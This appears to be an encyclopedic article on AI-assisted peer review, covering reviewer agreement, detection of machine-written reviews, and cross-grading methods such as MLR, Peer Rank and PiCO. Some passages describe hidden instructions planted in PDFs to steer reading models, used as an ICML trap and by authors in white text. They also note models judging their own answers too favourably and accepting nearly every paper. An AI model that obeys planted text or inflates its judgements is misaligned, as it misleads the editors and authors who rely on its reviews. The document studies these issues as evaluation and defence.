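# AI-assisted peer review in which language models and people grade each other's work

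## Peer review, language models, and who can grade whom

In peer review, other researchers in the field read a research paper, write down its merits and faults, and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. In AI-assisted peer review, a language model does some or all of that reading. The model can summarise and criticise a paper, and other models and people can grade both its criticisms and the reviews that people wrote. Researchers disagree about how much of the job models should take. Some would have them replace routine human reviews, others want them to assist human reviewers, and others would keep them out of the judgement altogether.

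### From submission to decision

Authors send their manuscript to a journal editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone (a "desk rejection"). If the editor thinks it is worth pursuing, they send it to outside experts, usually one to three, who normally stay anonymous and work separately. Each expert returns a report that recommends accepting the paper, asking for changes, or rejecting it. The authors revise the paper and answer the reports, and the editor decides. The reports are advisory, though editors mostly follow them.

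In computer science, a conference is often a paper's final place of publication, and it reviews all submissions at once on a fixed schedule. Authors submit by a deadline, and several reviewers score each paper and write comments. The authors have a short time to reply, then the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, summarizes the reviews and recommends a decision. More senior chairs settle borderline cases. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, counted 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. The process took three months, and ICML accepted 26.6% of the papers. Some of the reviewers had submitted papers themselves, and the conference required them to review.

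In its current round, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives each main-track paper two reviews plus one AI-generated review, which does not count toward the decision. Only papers that pass this phase get further reviews and an author reply. AAAI was due to issue the first rejections on 24 September 2026 and plans to announce final decisions on 30 November.

### What a language model is

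A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on billions of pieces of writing, which *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes as ranging from Homer to an ice cream shop's blog. They then tune it using the choices of people who compare several of its answers and mark the one they prefer. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, made up of instructions and any material they apply to.

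An AI review is a review of a paper written by a language model, and it can be produced with a short prompt. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, generated AI reviews with a five-sentence prompt that told the model to act as a reviewer for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and an overall assessment, and set a length of 200 to 400 words. Verma based his prompts on a conference's guidelines for reviewers. More elaborate systems run the model several times and let it search the literature or inspect code. The term "AI reviewer" refers to the model together with its prompts, tools and processing steps.

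### More papers, and more machine-written reviews

Submissions to the large AI conferences have grown faster than most institutions could handle. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, had 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI received nearly 29,000 main-track papers for its 2026 conference. About 23,000 remained after it checked them against its submission rules, nearly twice the number it had reviewed the year before. The organisers wrote on the AAAI blog that they were worried as they watched the number of abstracts pass 30,000.

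Conferences can add reviewers fast enough to keep up with submissions, but expertise is harder to add. Verma notes that AAAI's programme committee tripled to 28,000 people in the year that submissions doubled. Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing without pay, and it is easy to understand why they might be tempted to hand the work to a model.

It is hard to measure how many reviewers use language models to write reviews, because reviews are anonymous and reviewers rarely have to disclose their tools. Shen and Wang trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and machine-written imitations of them, then ran it on later years. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, none from 2023, 7.3% from 2024 and 20.0% from 2025. At *Nature Communications*, it flagged 12.3% of reviews from 2025. The near-zero results for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the classifier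 rarely flags human-written reviews. It may well miss machine-written ones, though, since all the imitations came from one model and one prompt. The detection company Pangram Labs similarly estimated that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely machine-written, and it found signs of AI use in more than half.

Surveys count any use of AI, so their figures are higher. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a poll by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI in peer review.

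ICML 2026 offers the best look at how much the answer depends on the instrument. The conference placed some reviewers under a ban on language models and allowed others limited use, and Kim, Deng and colleagues looked for use under the ban in three ways:

- A trap. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that told any language model reading them to insert two odd phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban contained the phrases.
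- An anonymous survey. 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. (Among those with permission for limited use, 91.5% had used one.)
- Pangram's classifier. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, it judged only 52.2% to be human-written, which leaves nearly half as wholly or partly machine text.

The trap catches only people who upload the file and leave the phrases in. The survey drew 1,486 responses from a committee of nearly 20,000, and the organisers had excluded the reviewers caught by the trap. The classifier can mistake a person's review for machine text if a model polished it. None of the three methods gives the true rate, but it would be surprising if the true rate were as low as the trap's. As a working estimate, about a fifth of reviews at ICLR are wholly machine-written, and half or more of reviewers use a model for something.

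### How far human reviewers agree

The obvious way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers. This assumes that human verdicts are stable enough to serve as a standard. NeurIPS has tested that assumption twice.

In 2014 the conference's chairs sent about 10% of the submissions through two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's work. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

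| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. It reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of those the other accepted, compared with 49.5% in 2014.

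Committees that drew lots at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance. If one counts a borderline "accept" against a borderline "reject" as agreement, disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0%. Rejections were also more consistent than acceptances, as one committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but was poor at identifying good ones. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted that year, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later.

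Their explanation for the inconsistency rests on a simple model of a score. The score $y_{i,j}$ that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ is a sum of three parts,

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the part common to all reviewers of the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gave $f$ a variance of 1.28 and $\epsilon$ a variance of 1.27. So once one corrects for harshness, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers do not share. The model predicts a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between the scores of two committees. The experiment found 0.55.

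Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, simulated pairs of committees from the public scores of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025 and found disagreement of 20–25%, with no robust trend even though submissions rose about 24-fold. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who calls the headline numbers exploratory. They may also be too low, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% for the real committees on the same kind of papers. The absence of a clear trend fits with the two NeurIPS results. Both NeurIPS experiments concern one conference in one field, but low agreement is a familiar complaint about journals too, and King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list it among the well-known problems of human review.

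If an AI reviewer is scored by how often its accept-or-reject verdict matches a committee's, a program that rejects every paper can score as well as a human committee. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two human committees agreed with each other on 77.0% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would have agreed with them on 77.3%, on average, because they accepted only 22.7%.

Comparing scores instead of verdicts would expose that trick, but other problems would remain. A reviewer with perfect judgement would still disagree with a noisy committee much of the time, so moderate agreement could come from either a poor AI reviewer or an excellent one. High agreement does not prove quality either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. A verdict also leaves out most of what authors get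 from a review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) object in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while raising entirely different problems.

Comparing a model's verdicts with human ones catches gross failures. Verma gave 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference to six OpenAI models, and four accepted nearly all of them. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Noise in the human decisions can't explain a gap that large.

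### Four directions of grading

If verdicts are a poor measure, the alternative is to grade the reviews themselves. Either people or models can write the reviews, and either can grade them, which makes four combinations.

In one study of people grading models, Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and some from AI reviewers. Each criticism, which the study calls a review item, addresses one aspect of a paper.

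Language models have been used to grade people's reviews. In a study of over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a language-model system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

Language models can grade other models' work. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MARG, in which several model-driven programs each criticise one aspect of a paper, such as its experiments or its clarity. A separate group of models then checks every comment for validity and clarity, and revises or discards it. A model that scores, ranks or checks a text is a model judge.

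People grade people. ICML's area chairs rate the reviews that come in for their papers, on a scale from 0 to 6.

In cross-grading, every participant, model or human, grades the output of the others, so that several of these directions operate at once.

### What a grade measures

A grade can measure agreement with other reviewers, usefulness to the reader, or truth. Suppose a reviewer writes that "the authors tested their method on only one dataset", but the paper's appendix has results on four more. The criticism is false, but three reviewers who all skipped the appendix will agree on it. The authors may also find it useful, because it can prompt them to move those results somewhere more visible. A complaint about a misplaced comma can be true but useless. A fatal error in a proof can be real and important even when only one specialist has noticed it.

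Area chairs' ratings come closest to measuring how useful a review is, or perhaps how useful it seems. In the ICML data, an extra 1,000 characters of review was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher on a standardised scale. Longer reviews may contain more, but an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022 found that evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information. Kim, Deng and colleagues therefore warn that a machine-written review could look better to an area chair without being more accurate. In the *Nature* study, the experts first judged whether a criticism was correct, and only then whether it was significant.

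The standard measures of a review's accuracy are precision, the share of its criticisms that are correct, and detection rate (also called recall), the share of the paper's known errors that it reports. Suppose a paper has 10 known errors and a reviewer makes 8 criticisms. An expert checks them and finds that 6 are correct and 2 are false positives, which report faults the paper does not have. Precision is then 6/8, or 75%. Of the 6 correct criticisms, 4 identify known errors, so the detection rate is 4/10, or 40%. The other 2 identify real faults that nobody had listed.

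A reviewer can easily do well on one of these numbers alone. A reviewer who makes only one criticism, about a known error, has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 10%. One who objects to every line will find nearly all the errors but also produce many false positives. Precision also depends on how the 2 unlisted faults are counted. In many tests, no expert checks each criticism, and anything not on the list counts as wrong. Under that rule, the same review has a precision of 4/8, or 50%.

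## How the procedure works: summary, critique, cross-grading and a combined result

A full AI review with cross-grading has six steps. A program converts the paper into something a model can read. A model summarises the paper and then criticises it, and the system checks the criticisms against the paper. Models and people grade several reviews of the same paper, and a formula or another model combines the grades. Few systems include all six steps, and an error in an early step tends to carry into later ones.

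### Origins in the grading of summaries

The procedure grew out of a problem in training language models. Developers tune models using human judgements, and if people miss mistakes, the model may learn to write answers that merely look right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried having a model point out the flaws. They expected that checking a criticism would take less effort than coming up with it, just as a bug is easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the line of code.

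The researchers worked with summaries of stories, Wikipedia pages and news articles. In one example, the task was to summarise a story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the king was Steve from Minecraft). They trained a model on tens of thousands of human-written examples, including critiques and judgements of whether a critique was valid and helpful.

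Then they asked paid labellers to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone. Others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt or edit them. The labellers with help found about 50% more criticisms.

Those extra criticisms could have been mistakes that labellers accepted because the model had suggested them. To check, the researchers used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, and had the writer judge the labellers' criticisms. Labellers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and those without help found it 27% of the time. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so labellers with help found more real flaws with almost no loss of precision.

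Unlike the unassisted labellers, the assisted ones mostly chose criticisms from a list. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models did not describe every flaw they could detect. The models were better at telling whether an answer had a flaw than at saying what the flaw was, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. If that holds for papers, a short list of criticisms is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

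These models predate ChatGPT, so the numbers matter less now than the design. By 2024 researchers had applied the same idea to whole papers, in systems such as MARG, and AAAI, a large conference, introduced AI reviews in its 2026 round. Criticisms of a paper are much harder to check than criticisms of a summary, which a labeller can compare with the original story. Checking a criticism of a paper may require the data, the code or a week with the proof.

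### Converting and summarising the paper

Many systems begin by extracting the text from a paper's PDF, which can scramble equations and lose charts. *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) at the company Sakana AI, describes Multi-Layered Review (MLR), a system that avoids some of these problems by giving the model the original PDF, which it can analyse as page images. *EGTR-Review* (2026) describes a system that works mainly from text. One of its stated limits is that it does not assess whether the figures and tables support the claims. Such a system may report that a comparison is missing when the comparison is in a chart it never received.

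Converting a paper to text can also add material that a person looking at the page won't see. Authors can put an instruction in tiny white letters, and text extraction will pick it up like any other sentence. Teo and colleagues planted such instructions in 50 rejected papers. Their system, which received each page as both image and text, detected the planted text in 8 of them.

Length is the next problem. LLM-Review, one of the older systems they tested, takes only the first ten pages and discards everything beyond 6,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). MLR caps the main text at ten pages and sends the appendix to a smaller model for a summary, which is meant to prevent complaints about things the appendix already covers. But the prompt for the summary covers only key experiments and implementation details, so the summary may well leave out a proof in the appendix.

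The summary of the main text matters even more, because the criticisms build on it. Suppose a paper trains a model on hospital records from 2019 and tests it on records from 2020, but the summary says it used the 2019 records for both. A sensible critic will object that the model was tested on data it had already seen, which follows from the summary but is false of the paper. And if the summary leaves out a questionable assumption, the critic can't object to it.

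A system can reduce this risk by giving the model the whole paper again at each step, as MLR does. MLR's second prompt also invites the model to correct misconceptions from the first reading, but the model still has to detect its own mistakes.

### Comprehension before criticism

MLR's main idea is that the model should understand a paper in some detail before reviewing it. The design follows a 2007 guide for human readers that recommends reading a paper in three passes. On the first pass, the model outlines the paper's type, context, assumptions and contributions. On the second, it reads more closely and takes notes on the main points, the evidence for them and any weaknesses. On the third, it picks a few points from those notes and writes the review, using the appendix summary and a literature report from a model with web search.

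To test it, Teo and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,164 altered papers, each with one inserted contradiction. They took 257 papers from five AI conferences and had one model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. A second model then rewrote a paragraph to contradict a chosen point in the network. For example, one paper describes a program that produces images more than 2,000 times faster than the usual method, and the altered version says that it is no faster.

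The network also provides a measure of severity, which is the distance between the altered point and the nearest main claim. The distance is 0 if the altered point is itself a main claim, and it grows with the number of links between the two. A third model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether each review had caught the contradiction.

| System | Caught, main claims | Caught, all contradictions |
|---|---|---|
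| MLR, four reviews | 73.4% | 41.0% |
| MLR, one review | 60.8% | 28.3% |
| MLR, all three passes in one prompt | 56.7% | 24.8% |
| LLM-Review with MLR's Claude model | 35.4% | 16.4% |
| LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% |

A large part of MLR's lead comes from the underlying model. Switching LLM-Review to Claude and removing the length limit raised its detection rate from 6.4% to 16.4%. MLR's design adds about another 12 percentage points.

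It is less clear how much of that comes from putting comprehension first. Splitting the work into three passes seems to matter little, since a single prompt containing all three sets of instructions did only 3.5 points worse, and it cut the cost by about two-thirds. That comparison is rough because the single prompt ran on only 497 of the altered papers. Teo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from guiding the model towards understanding the paper, however many prompts it takes. That may be right, but their only comparison using the same model without such guidance is LLM-Review, which also has a different prompt and works from extracted text instead of the PDF. The results are consistent with the idea that comprehension should come first, but they did not test a version of MLR that criticises first and summarises afterwards, or one that skips the summary.

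The benchmark counts the contradictions a system catches but not its false positives, so a system can improve its score by making more criticisms, which partly explains why four reviews do better than one. The contradictions may also be easier to notice than real mistakes, because human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not flow naturally from the surrounding text.

MLR did worse on real errors. The researchers ran it on 211 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, that their authors had withdrawn with an explanation. Its reviews named the exact problem the authors gave for 16.1% of the papers, and a similar problem for 26.1%. The best of the other systems reached 18.5% on the looser measure. MLR's rate fell from 32.2% for papers of up to ten pages to 14.3% for papers of 21 to 30 pages, probably in part because the system can take in only a limited amount of text.

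### Checking the criticisms

The next step is to check each criticism against the paper. The checker needs the paper itself. In the hospital example, a checker with only the summary would confirm the false objection.

The simplest check is to have other models review each criticism, as MARG does. *EGTR-Review* describes a system that ties comments to evidence in the paper, so that a person can trace each one to its source. This makes invented criticisms easier to spot, but a criticism can quote the main text accurately and still be wrong if the answer to it is in the appendix.

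Some checks use tools outside the model. The reviewer described in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims, checks mathematics with computer algebra and runs code to test numerical claims. A calculation is much better evidence than a second opinion from the same model, though it covers only part of a review. Computer algebra can confirm that an equation follows from the one before it, but not that either equation suits the problem.

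A check can also remove true criticisms. Under MLR's final prompt, the model must ignore all weaknesses about the timeline and about "infeasibility or unrealistic experimental results". Such a rule is understandable because a model has little information about what happened after its training ended, so it may wrongly call a new dataset or a record score impossible. But results that look too good are sometimes the first sign of a problem with an experiment, and a reviewer following this rule would not mention them.

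### Grading the reviews

A grader can score each review, rank several, or choose the better of two. Scores depend partly on how harsh or lenient each grader is. Choosing between two reviews avoids that problem, but the order in which the grader sees them can affect the choice. In *PRD*, Li, Patel and Du (2023) had GPT-3.5 and human graders compare answers written by people and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3's answer 73.7% of the time when it came first and 59.5% when it came second. Human graders preferred GPT-3's answer 57.9% of the time when it came first and 59.5% when it came second. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders.

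Human graders have their own interests, which can affect their grades. In 38 sessions where researchers submitted their own manuscripts to MLR, they agreed with 92% of the comments they rated in the "strengths" section and 68% of those in the "weaknesses" section. They also tended to rate harsher reviews as less helpful (correlation −0.29). In a sample this small the correlation could be chance, but it would not be surprising if authors preferred lenient reviewers. The 68% is also hard to interpret, because an author may reject a criticism for being wrong or for being unwelcome.

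Model judges make mistakes even on narrow questions. In the contradiction benchmark, the judge only had to say whether a review had caught a known error. For one contradiction, the researchers planned to remove a scaling factor from an equation. They first tested judges on a critical outline of the original paper, which still had the factor. The outline complained that the factor was arbitrary, and GPT-4.1 wrongly credited it with catching the contradiction. The o3 model got this case right, which is one reason the researchers chose it. But when they gave o3 reviews of altered papers that had caught the contradiction, it recognised only 86.8% of the catches, so the true detection rates are probably a little higher than those in the table.

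Grading whole reviews for quality is more open-ended, and most methods for it combine grades from several graders. The next three methods come from experiments in which models graded answers to ordinary questions. The same arithmetic works for reviews if the question is "review this paper" and each answer is a review.

### Peer Rank and Discussion

Li and colleagues proposed two ways for models to grade each other. In Peer Rank, every model answers every question, and every model then judges pairs of answers, including its own. A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0. Let $W_r^c$ be the win rate of contestant $c$ according to grader $r$. The score of contestant $c$ is the weighted average

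$$s_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_r^c,$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the weight of grader $r$. All graders start with the same weight. After each round, the method sets the weights from the graders' own scores as contestants:

$$\alpha_r = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_q (s_q - s_{\min})}.$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The method then recomputes the scores with the new weights and repeats until the scores stabilize. The process resembles PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more.

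The researchers tested it with five models on 80 questions and collected human judgements of the models' answers. The table shows win rates according to different graders. The final weights for GPT-4 and Claude are the published values, and the other three were calculated from the formula.

| Contestant | People | GPT-4 alone | Models, equal weights | Models, final weights | Weight as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
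| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude | 68.9% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 68.5% | 37.7% |
| Vicuna | 38.9% | 34.0% | 39.3% | 37.6% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 5.3% |
| PaLM-2 | 28.6% | 24.5% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 0% |

As the only grader, GPT-4 rated itself too highly and put GPT-3.5 slightly ahead of Vicuna, while people preferred Vicuna. The panel got the order right, even with equal weights. The learned weights mostly brought GPT-4's win rate closer to the human figure. They also made the panel of five act almost like a panel of two, since GPT-4 and Claude together hold 86.5% of the weight.

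On individual comparisons, the weighted panel matched the human majority 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. A panel of just GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 reached 66.6%, so the remaining graders added only 0.7 percentage points. The number of judgements grows with the cube of the number of models, so a large panel requires many more judgements for a small gain.

In the second method, Peer Discussion, two models judge a pair of answers separately, then read each other's reasons and argue for up to four turns. On 140 questions, GPT-4 alone agreed with human experts 72.9% of the time and Claude alone 67.1%. After discussion, agreement was 74.3% when GPT-4 went first and 72.9% when Claude did, the same as GPT-4 alone.

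The speaking order matters because the model that opens the discussion rarely changes its judgment. When the two models initially disagreed, GPT-4 never changed its judgment if it had opened. GPT-4 also held its position most often overall, in 174 discussions, compared with 94 for Claude and 76 for GPT-3.5. This helps when the model that holds its position is the better judge, as it was here. In a discussion about a paper, a model that holds to a wrong reading could win in the same way.

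### PiCO

Peer Rank uses a fixed rule to turn scores into weights. Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, let a program search for the weights instead. Models answer questions, and randomly chosen other models judge anonymous pairs of answers. The score of model $j$ is the total weight of the judgements that went its way:

$$G_j = \sum_{\text{comparisons won by } j} w_s,$$

where $w_s$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the grader $s$ who made the judgement. The program then looks for the weights

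$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \ \mathrm{corr}\big(G(w),\, w\big),$$

that is, the ones for which the models' scores and their weights as graders correlate most strongly. Changing a weight changes the scores, so the program has to adjust both together until high-scoring models have high weights and low-scoring ones have low weights. It also repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring model from the graders, until 60% of them are gone.

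The procedure assumes that models that give better answers are also better at grading, which Ning and colleagues call the consistency assumption. They tested it with 15 models by setting the weights by hand according to a human ranking of the models. The numbers below are rank correlations between the resulting ranking and the human one on three sets of questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

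| Weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models weigh least | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All equal | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Best models weigh most | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Weights found by PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The first three rows only weakly support the assumption, since giving the best models the most weight improved the correlation by just 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weights. PiCO's own weights did far better, even though the hand-set weights came from the true ranking. The assumption alone can't explain this difference, which probably arises because PiCO can concentrate the weight on a few good graders, whereas the hand-set weights fell in even steps from 1 to 0 and so gave mediocre graders considerable influence.

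In a wider comparison, PiCO matched or beat every other method, including Li and colleagues' method, which reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. But one strong judge can do nearly as well as a weighted panel of weaker ones. Claude 3 alone matched PiCO's correlation of 0.90 on Chatbot Arena and came within 0.05 of PiCO on the other two datasets.

The consistency assumption is harder to justify for reviews of papers. Writing a good criticism takes knowledge of the field, while grading one takes careful checking against the paper, and a model might be better at one than the other. PiCO's formula also uses no human grades. It looks for weights that make scores and influence agree. If the top-scoring models owe their scores partly to a taste that the graders share, the formula will give those models more influence and won't correct for that taste.

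### LLM Council

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program that asks several models the same question. VentureBeat reports that he wrote it over a weekend, mostly with AI assistance. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes him as saying that the models "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response.

The program works in three stages. First, it sends the question to all the models at once. The default models are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Next, it gives each model the others' answers without names and asks it to rank them by accuracy and insight. Finally, the chairman model, which was Gemini in Karpathy's setup, receives the question, all the answers and all the rankings, and writes a single reply.

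The chairman model decides how much each ranking counts instead of using set grader weights, so nobody can recompute its decision as they could an average. It can keep or drop a good point that only one model raised. In Karpathy's setup, the chairman's own answer was also among those it combined. Removing names stops a model from favouring itself or a rival by label, but wording and layout may still reveal the writer.

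Karpathy found that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own. When he used the council on book chapters, they consistently rated GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and Claude as the worst, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. This is one reader's impression and not an experiment, but it illustrates how models on a panel can agree with each other and still disagree with the person using it.

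More recent systems apply similar designs to papers. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), specialised model reviewers write separate reviews, question each other's points and cast weighted votes before a chair writes the result. In the study's tests, papers revised with this feedback improved even though the system made fewer comments. A conference can also choose not to combine reviews, as AAAI does with its AI reviews.

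### A worked example with three graders

Suppose models A, B and C have each reviewed the same paper, and each grades the other two reviews from 0 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Grader | A's review | B's review | C's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 4 |
| B | 7 | – | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 | – |
| Plain average | 6.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

B wrote the best review according to the other two, and C the worst. Now weight each grader by its own average, on the assumption that better reviewers are better graders. A's review has grades from B (weight 8.5) and C (weight 4.5), so its score becomes

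$$\frac{8.5 \times 7 + 4.5 \times 6}{8.5 + 4.5} = \frac{86.5}{13} \approx 6.65.$$

In the same way, B's score becomes (6.5 × 8 + 4.5 × 9)/11 ≈ 8.41, and C's becomes (6.5 × 4 + 8.5 × 5)/15 ≈ 4.57. The order stays the same and the scores barely change, because weighting matters only when strong and weak graders disagree, and these three mostly agree.

Next, suppose C writes in a style that A and B both like, perhaps with confident headings and a long list of points, and each adds 2 points for it. A now gives C a 6 and B gives C a 7, so C's plain average rises from 4.5 to 6.5, which ties C with A.

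Weighting does not break the tie. With the new averages as weights, A's score is (8.5 × 7 + 6.5 × 6)/15 and C's is (6.5 × 6 + 8.5 × 7)/15, and both come to 6.57. The stricter formula from Peer Rank would give B all the weight, but B now grades both reviews at 7, so they would still tie. C has also gained influence as a grader, with its share of the weight in A's score rising from 35% to 43%, although its judgement has not improved.

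The models' grades can't show why C's score went up, because A and B would have given the same grades if C had found two more real errors. In the model of scores from the NeurIPS experiment, the shared taste becomes part of $f$, the component common to all reviewers, which is supposed to represent quality. Adding more models helps average out their individual preferences, but if they favor the same style, the extra 2 points remain.

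A person then checks the three reviews against the paper and gives A a 7, B an 8 and C a 4. The models' averages are within half a point of these grades for A and B, but 2.5 points higher for C. That gap is new information because the person did not add points for style.

If the human grade counts as one more vote, the averages become 6.67 for A, 8.33 for B and 5.67 for C. This breaks the tie, but C still keeps two-thirds of the boost it got from its style, and it would keep even more with ten models on the panel. The human grade is more useful as a check on the model grades, because a large gap between them is a reason to read C's review.

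The gap on one review doesn't show whose grade is right, because the person may have missed something or may just be harsh. If the models consistently graded C's reviews of 50 papers about 2 points higher than people did, but did this only for C, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Someone could then rewrite C's reviews in a plainer style, keeping the same criticisms, and have the models grade them again. If the extra points disappeared, they came from the style.

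## The case for replacing routine human reviews

Some researchers think journals no longer need to send every paper to human reviewers, because AI reviews are now better, faster and cheaper. Editors would still decide what to publish. King and Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, make the most developed case for this view in an October 2026 working paper. They say earlier researchers had recommended AI only as a supplement to human reviews.

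### The reviewer a journal can actually get

Much of the argument depends on what AI reviews are compared with. Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thinks the right comparison is the median reviewer. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes that reviewer as tired, overburdened and working for free. Bloom used Anthropic's model Claude to review a paper he had already submitted to a cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the review before submitting.

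Human reviews are also slow. Turner and two colleagues proposed AI as a partial remedy for overburdened peer review in a paper that has been in peer review for more than six months. They returned a revision in under a week, but at least one reviewer was unavailable or didn't respond. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler objects to authors waiting half a year for reports that their own AI could have produced in less than a minute. More careful AI reviews take longer, but they still averaged only 1.4 to 16.3 minutes according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on a medical preprint. King told Times Higher Education to imagine a review process that takes a week and a half. Most of that time would presumably go to the author's reply and the editor's reading.

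Even opponents tend to concede that AI reviews are much cheaper. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, rejects replacement but calls the economic argument for it "close to irrefutable". He guesses that a paid human review of the kind King and Worthington studied costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, while an AI review costs cents. A review by a model that reasons at length and searches the web may cost more, but a few dollars would hardly change the argument. Musgrave adds that a model reads the last pages of a paper as closely as the first.

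King also thinks AI reviews are more candid. He told Times Higher Education that authors, reviewers and editors try not to offend each other, and that AI "takes away that sycophancy". This is the least convincing of the advantages, because King and Worthington themselves list excessive leniency among the known worries about AI reviewers, and four of six models in Verma's test accepted nearly every paper.

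None of this helps if the AI reviews are bad, so the case for replacement depends mainly on whether they are as good as human ones.

### The rapidPeer experiment

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a service their institute developed. University faculty send the service a draft before submitting it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose reviewers from other institutions, and the author and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The service pays the reviewers well and asks them to read the entire paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and help the author revise.

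These reviews appear to be much better than what journals usually get. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after delivery, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Former journal editors whom the researchers consulted informally said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study includes every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two. The researchers believe people wrote all the reviews, because many predate ChatGPT and neither the quality nor the style changed over time.

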